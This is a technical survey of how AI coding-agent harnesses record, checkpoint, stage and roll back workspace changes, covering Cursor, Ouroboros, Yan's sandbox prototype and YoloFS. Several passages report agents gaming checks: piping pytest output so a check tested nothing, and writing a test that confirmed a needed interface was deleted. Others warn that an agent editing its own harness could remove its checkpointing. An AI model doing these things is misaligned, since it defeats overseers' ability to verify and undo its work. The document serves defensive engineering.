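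Other reports on that forum are weaker evidence, since most come from single users. One user wrote in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* that a test version of Cursor rolled back only the main agent's changes. Another user described in *Restore Checkpoint button missing in local Agent chat despite checkpoints on disk* finding about 69 checkpoint folders in Cursor's application data and having the agent restore files from them manually. This helped, but it also means the agent could access its own checkpoints.

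The tool itself can also damage the workspace. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported that his uncommitted changes had vanished during an agent session. Cursor's staff replied that checkpoints use neither command. They attributed the loss to an apparent bug in an internal editor operation and said he could probably recover the changes from the stash.

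### What a complete delta needs

Recording the state once before a task and once after it shows what changed, but not when or through which command. Some harnesses block an agent's first edit until the agent has received a plan. *Before the First Edit?* (Varun, 2026) examined whether the plan arrives before the first change to a source file, which required a more detailed record.

A product that makes checkpoints only when the agent uses its editing tool could miss changes made through shell commands. Varun examined 500 public runs of PAUSE, a planning method that waits for a request to the editing tool, in a harness called Pi. The method never triggered in 239 runs, yet 136 of those ended with a changed Python file. In 90 of the 136, a call to the editing tool failed and a later shell command appeared to write to the same file. The logs don't settle whether shell commands made the changes,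 because only seven runs contain direct evidence: identical read commands just before and after the shell command returned different text.

Varun's remedy is to record the workspace immediately before and after every action. The record has to cover tracked, staged and newly created files. A plain `git diff` is not enough, because it compares the staging area with the files on disk and so misses edits the agent has already staged. It also omits new files that nobody has added. In a large workspace, a program that watches for file events can suggest which paths changed, but a content hash should confirm each one. Tool calls and file changes also need to be recorded in a single sequence, so that a reviewer can tell whether an approval came before the change it was meant to cover.

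With hashes on both sides of an action, a verifier no longer has to rely on the command's reported result:

| | Hashes unchanged | Hashes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Command reports success | nothing happened | ordinary change |
| Command reports failure | clean failure | failed, but changed files anyway |

The last case is easy to miss in a log of commands. Varun's validation suite tests it with a command that changes a source file and then exits with an error code. The suite runs 13 prescribed actions in each of three Python projects, each in a fresh workspace. The hash-based recorder agreed with a direct comparison of the target file's bytes in all 39 cases: 24 changes to package source and 15 non-changes. This is good evidence that the recorder works on these actions, but both methods read the same files, so their agreement can't reveal changes that neither checks for.

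The suite also tested a rule that searches the text of shell commands for signs that they write to files. Among 30 shell actions, the rule caught 6 of the 21 real changes and raised 3 false alarms, all for commands that rewrote a file with identical contents. The 15 misses came from five kinds of command, each repeated in three projects. Varun deliberately chose difficult cases, so the results show which commands such a rule can miss but don't measure how often agents use them.

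Holding only editing-tool requests put guidance before 3 of the 24 changes. Holding every request covered all 24, but also interrupted the 15 actions that changed no package source. This trade-off is easier for checkpoints, because an unnecessary checkpoint uses some time and disk space, while an unnecessary plan may redirect the agent. That favours a checkpoint before every action that could write, if the copies are fast and small enough.

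An ordered record also lets somebody repeat the work. In a later study of 76 agent runs, Varun rebuilt each starting version and reran the recorded actions without calling the model. All 76 reproduced every recorded file hash, and 75 also reproduced the tools' output exactly, while the other printed a different temporary folder name. This probably worked because the agents had no network access and a restricted shell, so little outside the recorded files could vary.

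One agent cut a 662-line module to eight lines, and the result still passed a syntax check. A verifier who saw the line counts in the delta would have known to look closer. Of the 15 runs that changed a file, seven passed the tests for their task and the regression tests that Varun could run, although four of those seven had incomplete regression lists.

Varun names several gaps in the record. The recorder hashes only ordinary Python files, so it misses other file types and symbolic links. It also misses writes that an action reverses before it ends, changes outside the observed folder, and interference from other programs running at the same time. The agents in the live studies always made their first change with an editing tool, so the studies never tested the recorder on an agent that writes through the shell first. The project's repository and full transcripts remain private, so other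 researchers can't yet repeat the checks.

### Changes during review

Even a complete delta can go out of date while reviewers read it. Suppose they approve a set of staged changes at 10:00, another process stages one more edit at 10:01, and the harness makes the Git commit at 10:02. The commit then contains an edit that nobody reviewed.

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in a harness whose agent rewrites the harness's own code. The harness fingerprints the staged diff, has a panel of models review it, and fingerprints it again before the Git commit. If the fingerprints differ, the harness aborts. Any write after a review also cancels that review, and a panel with too few responses cannot record a clean pass. The harness also ties the results of its verification commands to the revision they ran on.

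A verdict depends on the baseline as well as the diff, so a fingerprint of the diff alone would not be enough. Recording the base's commit hash and the resulting tree's hash would identify both. The staging area can also change in the short time between the second check and the Git commit. Passing the reviewed tree's hash to `git commit-tree` ensures that the Git commit still contains exactly what the reviewers approved.

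In one long deployment, the agent made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself, and the review blocked 63.5 percent of recent attempts. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report how many of the blocked changes were faulty, and they acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots.

Ouroboros also lets subagents make changes in separate worktrees. Only the parent agent can merge those changes, after checking each patch's hash and the paths it touched.

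Review does not protect work that has not yet reached a Git commit. The paper reports one near-total deletion of an uncommitted worktree, which triggered an existing rescue mechanism before an operator reset the system. It does not explain what caused the deletion, how the mechanism works or how much of the work survived, so the case shows only that the mechanism activated when it was needed. Razzhigaev and colleagues take from this that a supervisor outside the agent has to keep the power to halt it or roll it back, because the agent may change its own code for preserving work. The same applies to automatic checkpoints, because an agent that can edit its harness could remove the step that makes them.

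## Copying the workspace before each risky command

Checkpoints that save only when an agent uses its editing tool can miss changes made through the shell. One remedy is to copy the whole workspace before any shell command that might change it. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a Python prototype that does this and treats each tool call as a database-style transaction.

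### The algorithm

1. A policy engine reads the command and assigns it to one of three classes. *Safe* commands only read or carry little risk, such as `ls` and `git status`. *Unsafe* commands are destructive, such as `rm -rf /` or `mkfs`, which formats a disk. *Uncertain* commands change something, such as `pip install` or `sed -i`, which edits a file in place.
2. If the command is unsafe, the harness refuses to run it.
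3. If it is safe, the harness runs it without making a copy.
4. If it is uncertain, the harness copies the workspace and then runs the command on the original.
5. The harness reads the command's exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. Zero conventionally means success. If the code is anything else, the harness restores the copy and returns an error.
6. If the code is zero, the harness deletes the copy and returns the command's output.

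If the command's exit code is zero, the new state is S0 + delta, meaning the original state plus the command's changes. Otherwise, the new state is S0. The delta is not checked separately, so the exit code substitutes for verification.

The command runs on the real files, and the copy is only a backup. Other programs can read half-finished changes, and restoring the copy would erase anything a colleague had saved in the meantime. Running the command in the copy would require no extra copying and would leave the real files unchanged until the changes are accepted. Python's virtual environments complicate this because they store absolute paths, so the harness would have to make the copy appear at the original path.

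### The evaluation

Yan tested ten scenarios on a Python project of about 250 MB. Five used valid commands, and five involved syntax errors, destructive commands or conflicting dependencies. Yan reports 20 attempts in each of four categories, all successful. The prototype ran the read-only commands, blocked the forbidden ones, rolled back the failures and kept the valid changes.

The 80 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Ten scenarios would have to run about eight times each to make 80 attempts, and the repeats add little because a fixed list should treat the same command the same way every time. Even if the attempts were independent, 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent. More importantly, no category covers commands that report success but do damage.

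The cost was extra time. A `pip install` took 4.69 seconds on average when run directly and 6.51 seconds in the prototype:

6.51 − 4.69 = 1.82 seconds

1.82 / 4.69 = 0.39

The overhead is therefore about 39 percent, but Yan reports 14.5 percent, which would be correct only if the command took 12.55 seconds. Neither timing is that long, and dividing by the longer one, 6.51 seconds, gives 28 percent.

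The delay in seconds is more useful than the percentage, because the copy takes equally long whatever the command does. It would also add 1.82 seconds to a `sed -i` that finishes almost instantly. At the same copying speed, about 137 MB per second, a 5 GB workspace would add about 36 seconds to each uncertain command. Yan gives no timing for a rollback, which probably takes about as long as the copy because it has to write the old files back.

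### Damage with exit code zero

An exit code shows whether a program detected an error. If an agent runs `rm -r` on the wrong folder, the command exits with zero once the folder is gone. The script that deleted 48,218 live files would also have exited with zero if it ended normally.

Even Yan's benchmark command can break a workspace and still exit with zero, the code for success. In a bug report reposted by the developer-tools company Lightrun, a user installed two lists of packages one after the other. The first list needed an old version of a shared library and the second needed a newer one. The installer, pip, printed an error about the conflict, installed the newer version anyway and exited with zero. An older report to pip describes the same outcome from a single install command. Because the exit code was zero, Yan's rule would delete the only copy of the working environment. Running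 `pip check` after each installation would catch such conflicts, because it exits with an error if it finds incompatible packages.

A pipe, which passes one command's output to another, can also hide a failure, because the shell normally reports only the last command's exit code. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, gave agents instructions with a test command that pointed to a folder that had since moved. The test program, pytest, ran no tests, but agents had piped its output through `tail`, which succeeded, so the shell reported success. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the fix tested nothing.

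In Yan's prototype, `pip install somepackage | tail -5` could hide a failed installation in the same way. The Bash setting `pipefail` makes the whole pipe fail if any part fails, with almost no extra time or storage. But it can also produce false failures. If `head` stops reading early, the program writing to it may end with an error, and the harness would then roll back a good change.

Using test results as the acceptance rule is better, provided the agent did not write the only test. In an example from *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark for removing obsolete code, an agent deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a test to check that the interface was gone. That test passed, but an existing test file that had previously passed now failed. Across the benchmark, 115 runs broke test files that had previously passed, and 72 of those runs also repaired at least one failing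 file. Recording test results before the agent makes changes would expose such failures, and would require one extra test run per task and almost no storage.

### Useful work with a non-zero exit code

The rule can also undo changes that should be kept, because a nonzero exit code doesn't always mean that something went wrong. `grep` exits with 1 when it finds no match, and pytest exits with 1 when any test fails. Suppose an agent uses a single command to write a new test and run it, to confirm that a bug exists. The test fails, as it should, and the harness deletes the test. As written, the algorithm also returns only a "State Rolled Back" error and not the command's output, so the agent doesn't learn how the test failed. Returning the output as well would add very little overhead.

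Rolling back also destroys the failed state. Jarmak warns against wiping a workspace before a retry, because that deletes the clues to what went wrong. The harness could save the failed state before restoring the old one. With Yan's copying method, this extra save would take another 1.82 seconds.

Rolling back a single command is often not enough. Suppose an agent renames a function with one command and then fails to update the calls to it with the next. Undoing only the second command leaves the program broken. *Cordon* (2026), a runtime for agents, therefore treats the whole task as a single transaction. It groups the staged file changes and pending external effects of several tool calls, and commits or rolls them back together.

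### Keeping the copy after acceptance

Yan's prototype deletes the copy after accepting a command. A later verifier then has no baseline to compare with and no copy to roll back to if someone discovers that the command did damage.

An example from *AgentRewind* illustrates what a kept copy is worth. An agent repaired an astronomy library and then ran a catalogue generator in the wrong mode, which overwrote six deliberately malformed test files with valid ones. The researchers compared three ways of continuing:

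- **Repairing the files without a snapshot.** The agent made new malformed files, which the library rejected as it should, but they did not match the originals. It met nine of the ten requirements.
- **Starting again from the beginning.** This brought back the original files but discarded the repairs to the library. None of 26 attempts met every requirement.
- **Returning to a snapshot from just before the generator ran.** The agent kept its repairs, recovered the original files and met all ten requirements.

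AgentRewind's designers chose this single case, and they don't give the generator's exit code. But a program that follows its settings normally exits with zero, and in that case Yan's prototype would have deleted the copy. AgentRewind saves a version at every step whatever the exit code, and its log lists the versions before and after each tool call. Undoing the whole task would have lost the repairs, so the case also shows that snapshots of individual commands are useful even when the whole task is the transaction.

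The copy also has to be complete. The prototype makes it with a standard Python module. Even the higher-level copying functions in Python's *shutil* lose a file's owner, group and access-control lists on Linux and similar systems, according to its documentation. If a database file is restored with the wrong owner, the database may be unable to open it. The copy also omits packages installed outside the project folder. As Yan acknowledges, a copy can't undo a request the agent has already sent.

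### Commands on the safe list

The prototype neither copies the workspace for safe commands nor compares it before and after them, so it has no record of what they changed. One of Yan's examples of a safe command, `git status`, does change a file. According to Git's *Merge branch 'jk/no-optional-locks'*, a documentation update, it refreshes the index file and writes it back by default. The write is harmless in itself, but a verifier comparing hashes of the whole folder would find a change that no recorded command explains. Git's settings can also name a program for `git status` to run, so an agent that edits those settings could use a safe command to run any script.

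A command that begins with a safe word can also overwrite a file. `ls > prices.csv` replaces the contents of `prices.csv` with a list of file names. A policy engine that checked only the first word would run it without making a copy.

Of the 12,483 agent shell commands examined in *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), about 70 percent contained no visible sign of a side effect, and only 5.3 percent contained a redirection such as the `>` above. The paper's system therefore ignores the command's text and monitors what programs ask the operating system to do. After each turn (one exchange between the model and the sandbox), it works out which files and running programs have changed. In a test on 2,063 hand-labelled turns, the system missed no changes and wrongly reported file changes in only 2.3 percent of the turns that had left files unchanged.

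A harness that worked this way would not need a safe list to decide what to record. It could also make fewer copies, because the state after one command is the baseline for the next. If a command changes nothing, the previous copy is still valid.

### What the repairs would cost

Wu and colleagues report about 117 turns per task in one set of benchmark runs. Depending on the agent and benchmark, between 13 and 30 percent of turns changed something worth saving. Detecting the changes took a median of 31 to 72 milliseconds per turn. They also tested snapshots in ZFS, a copy-on-write filesystem, which took at most 22 milliseconds each on fast drives. Combining these figures with Yan's 250 MB project and 1.82-second copy gives a rough estimate for one task, assuming one command per turn:

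| Method | Added time | Storage if the harness keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy at every command | 213 seconds | 29 GB |
| Full copy only after a command that changed something | 28 to 64 seconds, plus 4 to 8 to detect changes | 4 to 9 GB |
| ZFS snapshot at every command | under 3 seconds | only data that later commands overwrite or delete |

Snapshots are the best of these options where the filesystem supports them. Yan's test system already stored its files on ZFS, but the prototype used ordinary copying so that it would also run on systems without ZFS. Switching the test system to snapshots would be a small change and would also preserve file owners and permissions. The project should have its own ZFS filesystem, because a rollback reverts the whole filesystem.

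Snapshots take up little space as long as commands only add files. If a command deletes 200 MB, the earlier snapshot keeps those 200 MB on the disk, but someone is also most likely to need a snapshot after a deletion.

Whether copying the workspace is worth the machine time depends on how often agents do damage. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark in which no task asked for a deletion, agents deleted files in 36 runs, or 0.12 percent (about one run in 830). If coding tasks had the same rate, ZFS snapshots would take about 36 minutes of machine time for every run with an unwanted deletion, and full copies at every command would take about 49 hours. The rate for coding agents may be quite different. The benchmark's figure also leaves out overwritten files, which were more common than deletions in the reports behind *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and other hidden side effects, which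 the YoloFS filesystem is meant to expose. Still, 36 minutes of machine time is a small loss compared with most lost work.

The harness should keep the copies at least until verification is complete, and preferably for some weeks longer, since users sometimes notice damage late. To save space, it could then delete the copies from the middle of the task and keep the one from the start. When it deletes that one too, it can keep a list of file hashes so that a verifier can still tell which files changed.

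## YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until a user accepts them

Staging keeps changes out of the real files until a user accepts them. A copy made before a risky command preserves the old state, but the command still changes the real files.

YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built after studying the 290 damage reports, stages changes inside the filesystem. Every program, whether `rm`, a Python script or a build tool, has to go through the filesystem to delete a file, so YoloFS doesn't need to interpret commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* uses the term *base* for the ordinary filesystem underneath, which holds the user's real files. Other programs can keep changing the base, unlike a baseline.

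### Why overlays fit poorly

Linux already has a union filesystem, OverlayFS, which collects changes in a writable upper layer. A user could run the agent on an overlay and inspect that layer afterwards, but this may not be enough.

One problem is that renaming a file from the lower layer copies the whole file, even if its contents stay the same. This happens because the upper layer mirrors the folder structure below it and keeps each file's contents under the file's path. According to Linux kernel documentation, OverlayFS by default returns an error when a program tries to rename a folder from the lower layer, and programs like `mv` respond by copying the folder and everything in it. The optional `redirect_dir` setting avoids this by copying only the folder's own entry and recording where its contents came from.

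The upper layer also merges the changes from all commands. If a formatter edits `app.py` and a test script then edits it again, the upper layer holds one copy with both edits, so nobody can undo only the second or tell which command made which change. To keep the edits separate, the harness would have to freeze the upper layer after each command and mount a new one on top.

That makes the stack taller, and Linux may have to search more layers to find a file. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, creating new files and reading untouched ones became slower as snapshots accumulated. After about 50 snapshots, OverlayFS failed because the list of layers exceeded the kernel's limit on the length of a mount option. Shorter folder names would allow somewhat more snapshots, but an agent can run hundreds of commands in a session.

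### Contents, paths and a journal

YoloFS stores contents and paths separately, using three structures:

- The *flat file store* holds the contents of new and changed files. Each has a number instead of a path.
- The *override tree*, kept in memory, gives the current destination of each changed path: a numbered file in the store, a location in the base, or nothing if the agent deleted it. A path that isn't in the tree leads to the same path in the base.
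- The *journal* is a file on disk that lists every change to the tree. YoloFS only ever adds to the end of it. The record types are S for staging new contents, R for renaming and D for deleting.

When a program first opens a base file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into the store and sends the writes to the copy. It skips the copying if the program is about to empty the file anyway.

The paper's example uses a folder `d1` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`. The first five commands below are from the paper, and the sixth adds a deletion.

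| Command | Journal record | Change in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `echo > d1/x` | `S d1/x 1` | `d1/x` led to itself in the base and now leads to stored file 1 |
| 2. `mv d1/y d1/x` | `R d1/y d1/x` | `d1/x` led to stored file 1 and now leads to the base's `d1/y`; `d1/y` leads to nothing |
| 3. `mkdir d3` | `S d3 2` | `d3` did not exist and now leads to stored item 2 |
| 4. `mv d1 d3/d2` | `R d1 d3/d2` | `d3/d2` leads to the base's `d1`, with the earlier changes to `x` and `y`; `d1` leads to nothing |
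| 5. `echo >> d3/d2/x` | `S d3/d2/x 3` | `d3/d2/x` led to the base's `d1/y` and now leads to stored file 3, a copy of `y` with a line added |
| 6. `rm d3/d2/z` | `D d3/d2/z` | `d3/d2/z` led to the base's `d1/z` and now leads to nothing |

The agent now sees a folder `d3/d2` with one file, `x`, which contains the old text of `y` plus an extra line. On the real disk, `d1` still contains the original `x`, `y` and `z`. The order of the records matters, because without the second one a reviewer could not tell that stored file 3 began as `y`.

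In YoloFS, only the fifth command copied existing contents, so if each file were 100 MB, it would have copied 100 MB. OverlayFS with its default settings would have copied `y` at the second command, then `x` and `z` at the fourth, at least 300 MB in total. With `redirect_dir` turned on, the fourth command would have copied no file contents, and OverlayFS would also have copied about 100 MB. The extra copying caused by renames is therefore a weaker argument against OverlayFS than its merging of commands.

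To commit, YoloFS replays the recorded actions on the base. To abort, it discards the staged data and resets the tree.

### Snapshots and travel

A snapshot in YoloFS is only a marker in the journal. YoloFS keeps a counter, the *generation*, which goes up by one at each marker, and labels every stored file with the generation in which it was created. When a program opens a stored file from an older generation for writing, YoloFS makes a new copy and leaves the old one unchanged.

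Suppose the agent takes a snapshot called "before-build" after the sixth command, which raises the generation from 0 to 1. A build script then adds a line to `d3/d2/x`. Stored file 3 belongs to generation 0, so YoloFS copies it to stored file 4 and the script writes there. Later writes to `d3/d2/x` go straight to file 4 until the next snapshot. Taking the snapshot copied nothing, and files the build doesn't change take no extra space.

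The journal only records changes to the tree, however, so it doesn't record a second write to file 4. If two commands edit the same file without a snapshot in between, their edits merge as they would in OverlayFS. To get a separate delta for each command, a harness has to take a snapshot before each one.

Returning to an earlier snapshot is called *travel*. Suppose the build turns out to have deleted source files and the agent goes back to "before-build":

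1. YoloFS takes a snapshot of the current state, so that nothing is lost.
2. It adds a travel marker to the journal. The build's records stay there but no longer count towards the current view.
3. It replays the records that still count, which rebuilds the override tree as it was at "before-build".
4. The kernel replaces the current tree with the rebuilt one in a single step.

The agent can continue from the old state, or return to the later one if going back was a mistake. The user can still inspect what the build did. Even if the agent has repaired all the damage, the user may want to know that the project contains a build script that deletes source files. The *Design and implementation* page on YoloFS's website contrasts this preserved history with ZFS, where rolling back to a snapshot discards everything after it. ZFS users can avoid the loss by cloning the old snapshot instead.

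### Who can accept the changes

The agent can take snapshots and move between them, but only the user can commit or abort its changes. An agent that wrongly treats its work as finished can therefore leave bad changes in staging but can't apply them to the real files.

This protection covers only programs that go through YoloFS. In the experiments, a hook redirected Claude Code's shell commands to YoloFS. Claude Code's built-in editing tools don't use the shell, so with that hook alone they would presumably still write to the real files. Running the whole agent inside YoloFS closes this gap. Claude Code's own checkpoints have the opposite problem, since they cover the editing tools but miss the shell.

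YoloFS keeps the journal and the stored files as ordinary files in a `.yolo` folder inside the project. That makes them easy to inspect, but a program running outside YoloFS could delete them along with the project, so YoloFS does not replace a backup elsewhere.

### Asking before a secret is read

Staging doesn't help with reading, because no rollback can undo a leak. YoloFS therefore checks permissions before each access, using rules attached to files and folders:

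| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| allow | the agent can read, write, create and delete |
| read-only | the agent can read but not change anything |
| deny | the agent can see the name but can't open the file |
| hidden | the file appears not to exist |
| ask | the program waits while the user decides; this is the default |

The most specific rule applies, so a user can allow a folder and hide one file in it. When a program tries to access a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can allow or deny that single access, or turn the answer into a rule for a whole folder.

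Landlock, a Linux security feature that Codex and Cursor use for their sandboxes, can tighten its restrictions after a program starts but can't loosen them. If an agent needs another folder halfway through a task, the user can't add it while the program is running. Codex and Cursor then offer to run the command again without a sandbox. YoloFS can loosen one rule and keep the others.

Rules for paths also cover more ways of reaching the same file, so an agent that can't read a key file with `cat` can't read it with Python either. But the user still has to know where the secrets are. In the experiments, files inside the project needed no permission, so an agent could have read the project's `.env` without a prompt unless the user had added a rule for it. YoloFS doesn't control the network, so once an agent is allowed to read a file, something else has to stop the contents from leaving the machine.

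### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would notice damage if they could see it. They wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command does something destructive, such as a formatter that deletes documentation or a clean-up script that deletes the README. They gave these tasks to Claude Code with YoloFS and to four tools without it: Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI. Claude Code and Copilot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini CLI on a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. These models date from early 2026, and all now have successors.

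With YoloFS, the agent saw a list of created, changed and deleted files after each command and could revert the changes. The researchers did not tell it to look for damage. It undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the other 3 it accepted the damage, but the changes stayed in staging, where a user could still reject them.

| What the agent could read before running the command | Undid the damage | Accepted the damage |
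|---|---|---|
| one script | clean-up, data migration | deployment |
| a Makefile (a file of build instructions) that calls a script | build, formatter | installation |
| three or more levels of scripts | test runner, packaging | none |
| nothing, because the program was already compiled | linter, optimiser | configuration fixer |

Whether the damage looked out of place seems to have mattered more than how well the command was hidden, which made little difference. A linter only has to report problems in code, so when the linter deleted two files, the agent found this "unusual for a linting tool" and reverted. After the packaging command deleted the source folder, the agent reverted and then traced the cause through three levels of scripts.

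In the 3 tasks where the agent accepted the damage, the changes resembled what the command was supposed to do. The deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent mentioned the deletion but considered it a normal part of deployment. The installation script overwrote `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults, which the agent judged "safe and expected for a dependency installation". The configuration fixer reset two settings files. The agent read both but mistook the new values for fixes.

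In all three tasks, the agent had a list of the changed files, but the list didn't show whether the user still needed the old contents. A better model might check with the user, but it couldn't get the answer from the list. This is a good reason to keep the changes in staging until the user has seen them, even if the agent is good at catching mistakes.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining one, it decompiled the optimiser and asked the user before running it. Copilot also failed 10, but in the packaging task it read the scripts and asked the user. Gemini CLI failed 9 and couldn't run the command in the other 2, so it avoided the damage without completing those tasks. Codex ran each command in its sandbox, hit a restriction and asked the user for permission to run the command outside the sandbox.

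YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* credits YoloFS with catching the damage in all 11 tasks and every other tool with catching none. This scoring is too generous to YoloFS. It counts the 3 tasks in which the agent accepted the damage, because a user could still have rejected the changes, but gives Codex no credit for asking the user every time. YoloFS does show the user which files a command deleted, while Codex shows only the command. But a user who accepts every list of changes without reading it would have lost files in those 3 tasks. A fairer comparison is how often the agent undid the damage without help, which was in 8 tasks with YoloFS and none without it.

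This large difference is reasonably good evidence that agents notice more damage when they can see what a command did. It is weaker evidence for YoloFS itself, because Claude Code without YoloFS had neither the list of changes nor the ability to revert. The experiment also didn't test a simpler harness that runs `git status` after each command, which might have prompted some of the same corrections in files that Git tracks.

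The projects were also tiny, between 10 and 41 lines of code, so the list of changes is only a few lines long and a deleted source folder stands out. A real build can create thousands of files, which makes one missing source file easy to overlook. A harness could help by listing deletions and changes to existing files before new files, since a build mostly creates new files. Nobody knows yet how often an agent would undo damage in a project of ordinary size.

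### 112 routine operations

All 11 of those commands were harmful, so they don't test whether an agent with YoloFS also undoes changes that the user wants. A second experiment gives some evidence that it doesn't. It used the 112 simple file tasks, some of which involved symbolic links and the rest ordinary paths inside or outside the project. A program answered every permission request with "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again".

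| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% |
| User interactions per task | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| – inside the project | 0 | 0.8 |
| – outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| – through symbolic links | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The success rates of 99 and 98 percent differ by a single task, so they are effectively the same. The number of interactions fell by more than half, and most of the reduction was inside the project, where YoloFS stages changes without prompting the user.

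Asking about paths instead of commands also makes "don't ask again" more useful. When the researchers told Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrote a long command with error checks and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. Accepting would have allowed in-place edits to any file. A rule for the exact command would have been little use, because Codex was unlikely to write the same command again. With YoloFS, the user allows access to the file or its folder, and that rule still applies when the command changes.

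However, the count leaves out the review before a commit. If a user reviewed the staged changes after every task, that would add at most one interaction per task and could bring the total to 1.4, more than Claude Code needed alone. YoloFS saves effort mainly in longer sessions, where one review covers many commands. But a long list of changes is harder to review well, so by the end of the session users may feel some of the same fatigue that permission prompts cause.

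Codex also needed 0.4 interactions per task, and it completed every task, so YoloFS had no advantage over it on these 112 tasks. The case for YoloFS over Codex's sandbox depends on the commands with hidden damage, where Codex's user had to decide before anyone could see what the command would do.

### What staging costs

Zhong and colleagues compared the speed of YoloFS with that of OverlayFS and BranchFS, a research filesystem from *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) that gives each of an agent's attempts its own copy-on-write workspace. They ran the tests on a 16-core server with an ordinary solid-state drive, using Ext4, a common Linux filesystem, as the base.

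| Test on a 1 GB staged file | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential reads from memory | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential writes | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random reads from memory | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random writes | −1% | −12% | −84% |

The percentages are differences in speed from Ext4 alone. YoloFS does well because it passes reads and writes straight to the base filesystem once a file is in the store. The test starts at that point, so it doesn't measure the copying that happens when a program first changes a base file. YoloFS copies the whole file, even for a one-byte change. At the speeds the researchers measured, copying a 1 GB file would probably take one to three seconds, and a program that adds a line to that file after every snapshot would cause a new copy each time. This hardly matters for source code, but with large databases or log files the copying could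 become slow and take up a lot of space.

Taking more snapshots did not slow YoloFS down, because it keeps the current tree in memory and never has to search older ones, though commits do take longer as the number of snapshots grows. Checking permissions slowed one common operation, looking up a file's details, by 4 percent and had a negligible effect on most others.

The researchers also replayed part of a developer's work on the Linux kernel, including building it, editing files and rebuilding it. YoloFS was as fast as Ext4 except for the final commit, which took an extra 3.5 seconds for more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18 percent slower than YoloFS. BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug. *Fork, Explore, Commit* reports that BranchFS creates a branch in under 350 microseconds and commits small changes in under a millisecond. Those figures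 don't include the reading and writing between those two steps, so they are compatible with the slow build.

An extra 3.5 seconds matters little at the end of a session. But a commit replays the actions on the real files one after another, so another program could presumably read a half-updated project during the commit. A user whose development server reloads whenever a file changes would be safer stopping the server first.

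### When the base changes

The most serious limit for verification is that the real files can change while the agent's edits are in staging. Suppose the agent edits `settings.json` at 10:00, and YoloFS copies the file into its store. At 10:05, a colleague changes a timeout in the real file. The agent doesn't see this change because its path now leads to the staged copy. If the user commits at 10:10, the staged copy replaces the real file and the colleague's change is lost.

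*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes no check for this. It says staging gives concurrent agents isolated views of a shared workspace, and it leaves conflict resolution between sessions to other systems. If the review compares the staged copy with the current file, the agent will appear to have changed the colleague's new timeout back. A careful reviewer could catch that, but this is a weak safeguard when the list of changes is long.

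If the agent has not changed a file, the file's path still leads to the base, so a colleague's edit to `utils.py` appears in the agent's view immediately. This keeps the view up to date, but a YoloFS snapshot therefore doesn't preserve `utils.py`. If the agent travels back to a snapshot from 10:00, it gets its own changes as they were at 10:00 on top of the base as it is now. A test that passed at 10:00 may fail in the same snapshot an hour later because the colleague has edited `utils.py` in the meantime.

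So a snapshot name is a reliable rollback reference for the agent's changes, but it doesn't identify the whole state that a verifier tested. To identify that state, the harness also has to record a baseline. It could store a hash of each base file when YoloFS first copies it, then check that the file still matches before the commit, roughly as Solitude does. To cover `utils.py`, which the agent only read, the harness would also have to record hashes for everything the agent and the tests read.

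A simpler approach is to give the agent a base that nobody else edits, such as a separate Git worktree. The commit then cannot erase anyone's changes. The user merges the result with colleagues' work through Git and tests the merged version.

BranchFS has a stricter rule for conflicts between agents. When one branch commits to its parent, the parent's other branches become invalid. This prevents one agent from overwriting another's work, but it also discards the slower agents' work. The rule makes sense when several agents attempt the same task and the user wants only one result. If the agents were working on different tasks, it would waste most of their work.

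### Linux and files only

YoloFS is a Linux kernel module, tested with Linux 6.8. Installing it requires administrator rights, which a user may not have on a company laptop or a hosted machine, and a bug in it can crash the whole system. BranchFS avoids both problems by running as an ordinary program, but this is probably a large part of why it is slow.

YoloFS would be well suited to a case like the deletion of 48,218 files, but it doesn't run on Windows, where that deletion happened. It covers the entire root filesystem, so if a script follows a link out of a test folder and deletes live files, the deletions appear in the list of changes under the live folder. With YoloFS, the agent would have had a chance to notice the deletions, and the user could then have discarded the deletions and kept the files. Depending on the rules, YoloFS might also have asked for permission before the script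 touched the live folder.

Staging covers only files, so a change made through a cloud service, or through a database server that was already running outside YoloFS, takes effect immediately. Travel also doesn't affect running programs. If a development server loaded its settings before the agent went back to an earlier snapshot, it still has the abandoned settings in memory. A test against that server would check a mixture of the abandoned settings and the restored files.

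## DeltaBox and restoring running programs together with files

Like any file-only rollback, restoring files in YoloFS leaves running programs unchanged. Suppose an agent works in a Python session that stays open between commands, and `settings.json` contains a tax rate of 0.20. The agent changes the rate to 0.25, and the session loads it into the variable `rate`. The harness then rolls the file back to 0.20, but `rate` is still 0.25, so the session keeps calculating prices with the abandoned value.

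In that session, a test for the 20 percent rate fails even though the restored file is correct, while a test for the 25 percent rate passes. A verifier that identifies the workspace by its file hashes would attribute that pass to a file containing 0.20. Edits to code cause the same problem, because Python keeps imported modules in memory and does not normally reread them. A baseline of files alone is therefore incomplete if any check depends on a program that was already running.

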